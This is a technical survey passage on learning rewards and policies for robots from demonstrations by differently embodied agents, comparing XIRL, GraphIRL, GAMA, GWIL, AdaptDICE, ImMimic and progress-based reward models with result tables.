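XIRL's encoder takes whole images as input, so it can fail when the background or colours change. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) replaces each image with a graph. A standard object detector draws a box around every object and around the hand. Each box becomes a node that holds its corner coordinates and its distances to the other boxes. A small network computes how each pair of nodes interacts and averages the results into one embedding. The cycle-consistency loss and the reward are the same as in XIRL. Representing the hand as a box removes much of the difference between bodies before learning starts.

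On X-MAGICAL, Kumar and colleagues held out one body and changed the colours and shapes in the scene. The long stick succeeded in 99 percent of episodes with their method, GraphIRL, and 56 percent with XIRL. The gripper succeeded in 58 percent with GraphIRL and 35 percent with XIRL. When the encoder learned from the varied scenes and the learner trained in the plain ones, GraphIRL led on three of the four bodies.

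They then learned rewards from 162 to 256 videos per task of people doing the task by hand, trained a robot arm in simulation, and ran the result on a real arm. The table gives successes in 15 real trials:

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Push a cube to a target | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Put a peg in a box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL clearly beats XIRL here. It leads the hand-written reward by only two trials on the pushing task, which could be luck, but in simulation it led by 83 percent to 51. During training, the boxes came from the simulator's record of where the objects were, so the reward never had to work from a real camera image.

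### Demonstrations that fail

Cycle-consistency assumes that every video ends in success. If some fail, the loss still favors matching the last frame of a failure with the last frame of a success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) measured the effect of failed demonstrations in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They added random actions to good X-MAGICAL policies, so that the demonstrations ranged from no blocks in the zone to all three. They trained the encoder on demonstrations from three bodies and used the medium stick as the learner.

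With successful demonstrations, XIRL pushed all three blocks into the zone. With the mixed set, it could not get any block near the zone. The researchers had given it examples of real goal states, so a bad goal embedding cannot explain the failure. The learned reward rose sharply towards the end of a failed attempt, as one would expect if the encoder had learned to treat late frames as good.

They tried three remedies based on human judgement:

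- **X-RLHF** drops the embedding and learns a reward $\hat r$ from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos. The probability that video $v_i$ is better than $v_j$ is proportional to $e^{\sum_{s\in v_i}\hat r(s)}$.
- **XTriplets** learns the embedding from ranked groups of three videos and keeps XIRL's distance to the goal as the reward.
- **XIRL-Buckets** needs only one rating per video, about 600 in all. It sorts the videos into 18 groups of similar quality and applies cycle-consistency only within each group.

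The table gives the share of pairs of new medium-stick attempts that each reward ranked in the right order, next to what the stick learned from it:

| Reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | 84% | Best, ahead of the true reward |
| X-RLHF | 85% | Good |
| XIRL-Buckets | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| Classifier of goal states | 76% | Poor |
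| XIRL, mixed data | 75% | Failed |
| XTriplets | 67% | Poor |

Ratings recovered much of the lost performance, though neither X-RLHF nor XIRL-Buckets matched XIRL on clean data. The "human" judgements came from the true reward, so the results show what feedback could achieve if people never made mistakes. The held-out body was also the medium stick, which is the easiest one to transfer to.

### Translating between two bodies

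A second approach learns a dictionary between the two state and action spaces. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, look for a state map $f$ from learner to expert and an action map $g$ from expert to learner. The learner then acts by translation:

$$\hat\pi = g\circ\pi_E\circ f$$

It converts its own state into the expert's terms, computes what the expert would do there, and converts that action back.

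This works if the maps meet two conditions. Any state-action pair of the learner that translates into an optimal pair of the expert must itself be optimal. And if the expert's action leads from one state to another, the learner's translated action must lead between the corresponding states. Kim and colleagues call two MDPs alignable if such a translation exists in either direction. They prove that in deterministic environments the translation turns an optimal policy for one MDP into an optimal policy for the other. A person with more joints than the robot can still be alignable with it, but only if the task needs no joints that the robot lacks.

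The GAMA algorithm requires demonstrations of other tasks, such as walking and jumping, from both bodies. Earlier methods needed these recordings matched frame by frame. GAMA only needs them paired by task, and the two bodies can move at different speeds. It adjusts the maps between the two bodies so that the learner performs these tasks well and its translated transitions look like the expert's to a discriminator. Each extra task rules out some wrong translations. For a new task, only the expert has to give demonstrations, and the learner needs no practice.

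Few users have such a library of shared tasks, and a new robot has none. The condition on transitions is also hard to meet. On the line, a translation that pairs the two starting cells and each walker step with one strider step must match the walker's cell 2 to the strider's cell 4, because each gets there in two steps. The walker would then stop halfway. Kim and colleagues also tested pairs of bodies that meet their conditions only roughly, and they report clear gains when no matched recordings exist.

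### Comparing distances inside each space

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, need no demonstrations from the learner's body at all. One expert demonstration is enough. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL), never compares an expert state with a learner state. It compares the distance between two expert states with the distance between two learner states:

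$$\mathcal{GW}^2=\min_u\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|d_E(x,x')-d_L(y,y')\big|^2\,u_{x,y}\,u_{x',y'}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are state-action pairs of the expert, $y$ and $y'$ are pairs of the learner, and $d_E$ and $d_L$ measure distance within each space. The coupling $u$ sets how much of each expert pair to match with each learner pair, and must account for all the time that both agents spend. The learner collects an episode, solves for the best coupling, and gives each of its state-action pairs a reward equal to minus that pair's share of the remaining mismatch. Then it improves its policy and repeats.

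A movement and its mirror image have the same distances between the cells visited. Suppose the expert visits cells 0, 2 and 4, and the learner starts at 0 with the same stride. Whether the learner walks right to 2 and 4 or left to −2 and −4, the distances between its cells are 2, 2 and 4. The mismatch with the expert is zero in both cases, but only the walk to the right reaches the goal.

The theorem in the paper has the same limit. If the two environments are identical apart from distance-preserving changes such as rotations and reflections, the policy that minimizes the mismatch is a distance-preserving copy of an optimal policy, but it may not be optimal itself. Fickinger and colleagues report that running the method with several random seeds finds an optimal policy in practice. Identifying the run that found it still requires either the true reward or a person watching.

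A few known pairs of matching states could settle the question. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests keypoint-guided transport when some such pairs are available. In the line example, knowing that the goal cells match would rule out the walk to the left.

### One demonstration from the learner's own body

Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, argue that users can usually get a little good data and much more bad data from the learner's body. Their method, AdaptDICE, learns only from recordings. In the default setting, it receives one expert trajectory and 60 or 101 unlabelled trajectories, mostly random movement, from the learner's body. It also receives 400 expert trajectories and 2,000 of mixed quality from the other body.

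AdaptDICE first trains a classifier on the learner's recordings, and its output gives every state-action pair a provisional reward. This is the log-ratio that SMODICE also uses, applied to actions as well as states. The method then learns two maps from the learner's states and actions to the other body's. It chooses them so that the other body's value function, applied to the translated recordings, agrees with the provisional rewards. Finally, it clones the learner's recorded actions with the weights

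$$w=\beta\,w_{other}+(1-\beta)\,w_{own}$$

where $w_{other}$ comes from the other body through the maps and $w_{own}$ from the learner's own recordings. The number $\beta$ should be large when the other body's weights are the more accurate.

The correct weights are unknown, so AdaptDICE uses the current $w_{own}$ in their place. The estimated error of $w_{own}$ is then its change since the previous round. If $w_{own}$ converges to incorrect values, the estimated error still falls to zero, and $\beta$ falls with it.

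The learners were a Hopper with an extra thigh, an Ant with a fifth leg, a Half-Cheetah with a second back leg, and a UR5e robot arm whose demonstrator was a different arm, the Panda. Chu and colleagues report returns, not success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Learner | AdaptDICE | Own weights only | Other body's weights only | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, extra thigh | 2,290 | 2,534 | 2,039 | 2,047 |
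| Ant, fifth leg | 3,673 | 3,922 | 1,048 | 86 |
| Half-Cheetah, second back leg | 4,171 | −2 | −2 | −15 |
| UR5e lifting a block | 38.5 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| UR5e opening a door | 139.5 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 9.6 |
| UR5e wiping a table | 19.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 9.8 |

AdaptDICE beat SMODICE on every task. The second column gives a better test of transfer because it leaves out data from the other body. On the five-legged Ant, the method did slightly better without the four-legged ant's data. Transfer clearly helped with the block and the door. It also accounted for the advantage on Half-Cheetah, though the standard deviation there was 2,659.

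Adding recordings from the learner's own body often helped more than the transfer did. Using 505 unlabelled trajectories instead of 101 raised the return to 10,106 for Half-Cheetah and 5,038 for the Ant.

Chu and colleagues also ran GWIL, which learned almost nothing on most tasks and scored −2,892 on the Ant. They trained it on fixed recordings instead of letting it practice, so these results are weak evidence about how well it works as Fickinger and colleagues designed it. But Chu and colleagues cite two other studies in which it struggled.

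### Learning from human video

Most recent work uses human demonstrators, since videos of people are plentiful. *ImMimic* (Liu, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combines 100 videos of a person doing a task with five demonstrations in which someone controls the robot remotely. Software estimates the pose of the person's hand and converts it to robot joint positions. The method then pairs similar movements in the human and robot recordings, allowing for different speeds, and trains a policy on blends of the paired data. The blends shift from mostly human data to mostly robot data during training.

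The experiments used two grippers and two robot hands, with ten trials per task. On picking up and placing a cube, policies trained on the robot data alone succeeded in 40, 100, 0 and 80 percent of trials, while ImMimic succeeded in every trial on all four. The improvement depended on the pairing, since the gripper that had scored 40 percent stayed at 40 with random pairs. The five-fingered Ability hand never managed to use a hammer, whatever the training data, because its short thumb spoiled the grip.

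After conversion, the two robot hands moved less like the person than the two grippers did, even though they are more like human hands. Liu and colleagues think the way each device is mounted and the arm's joints also matter.

ImMimic returns a policy, whereas work on rewards has moved towards large models that estimate progress across many tasks. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes models trained on 24 collections of video, of which 20 show real robots, two show people and two are simulated. Each frame is labelled by its position in time, so a frame 40 percent of the way through a demonstration counts as 0.4 progress. This puts recordings of different lengths on one scale, but it also counts a pause or a fumble as progress. Robometer, included in the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), tries to fix this by adding comparisons between whole attempts and training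 on failed ones. Mattson and colleagues' results suggest that both should help.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) translate the learner's camera view into the expert's setting and reward the learner for views to which a model of the expert's videos assigns high probability. They do not use progress to compute the reward.

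Human video alone is often not enough. *TimeRewarder* (2025) reports tests on three simulated robot tasks with 20 human videos and one demonstration by the robot itself. Rewards learned from either source alone gave low success rates, and rewards learned from both did much better. The other methods differ widely in what they ask of the learner's own body:

| Method | Data from the other body | Data from the learner's body | What it returns |
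|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, GraphIRL | Successful videos, with several bodies or varied scenes | None, but practice | Reward |
| GAMA | Demonstrations of the new task and of shared tasks | Demonstrations of the shared tasks | Policy |
| GWIL | One demonstration | None, but practice | Policy |
| AdaptDICE | 2,400 trajectories, 400 of them labelled expert | One expert trajectory and many poor ones | Policy |
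| ImMimic | 100 human videos | Five demonstrations | Policy |

### A reward or a training signal?

Zakka and colleagues aim to extract a definition of the task that does not depend on the agent, and there is a good case that XIRL does so. Its reward depends only on camera images, and it trained an agent whose body was not in the encoder's training data, which copying anyone's actions could not do. It also ranked successes above failures most of the time. If the demonstrator only wants the blocks in the zone, a reward that peaks when they are there is close to what IRL is supposed to find.

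How useful a learned reward is for training is evidently a separate question from how well it agrees with the demonstrator's reward. In XIRL's best result, training on the learned reward worked better than training on the true reward, whereas a perfect copy of the true reward could only have tied. The gain comes from rewarding intermediate steps. Mattson and colleagues found that XIRL's reward rises even while the stick moves away from the zone to fetch another block. X-RLHF's reward resembled the true one more closely, with a jump for every block, but the stick learned less from it. In their table, XIRL-Buckets ranked attempts less accurately than XIRL did on mixed data but was far better to learn from.

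The difference matters when a learner can make faster progress by giving up the chance to finish. Suppose it can either reach 80 percent progress at once and then be stuck, or stay at 30 percent for five steps and then finish. Let the reward be minus the squared distance to the goal, with $\gamma=0.9$. Getting stuck gives a reward of $-0.04$ at every step, for a discounted total of $-0.4$. Finishing gives $-0.49$ at each of the five steps, for a discounted total of $-2.0$. The learner therefore prefers to get stuck, although the demonstrator would not.

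A progress measure also cannot distinguish what the demonstrators wanted from what their bodies required. If every demonstrator has to go behind the blocks to push them, the measure treats being behind the blocks as progress. A learner with a suction cup could drag the blocks from the front, but it would receive less reward for starting there. Pooling methods can in principle separate goals from physical constraints because they model each demonstrator's dynamics, which XIRL does not. The videos also show no accidents, and when a simulated arm bumped into a drawer instead of opening it, XIRL's reward still gave partial credit for the approach. That credit helps early in training, but it would be wrong for a demonstrator who cared about not hitting the drawer.

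One remedy is to use progress only as a hint. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a vision-language model estimates progress between 0 and 1, and the estimate serves as the potential $\Phi$ in potential shaping, on top of the task's own reward. As long as the estimate depends only on the state, this shaping does not change which behaviour is best, whatever the learner's body. The task's own reward therefore determines whether finishing is better than getting stuck. The drawback is that someone must supply that reward, for example as a signal that detects success, when the purpose of IRL was to infer it.
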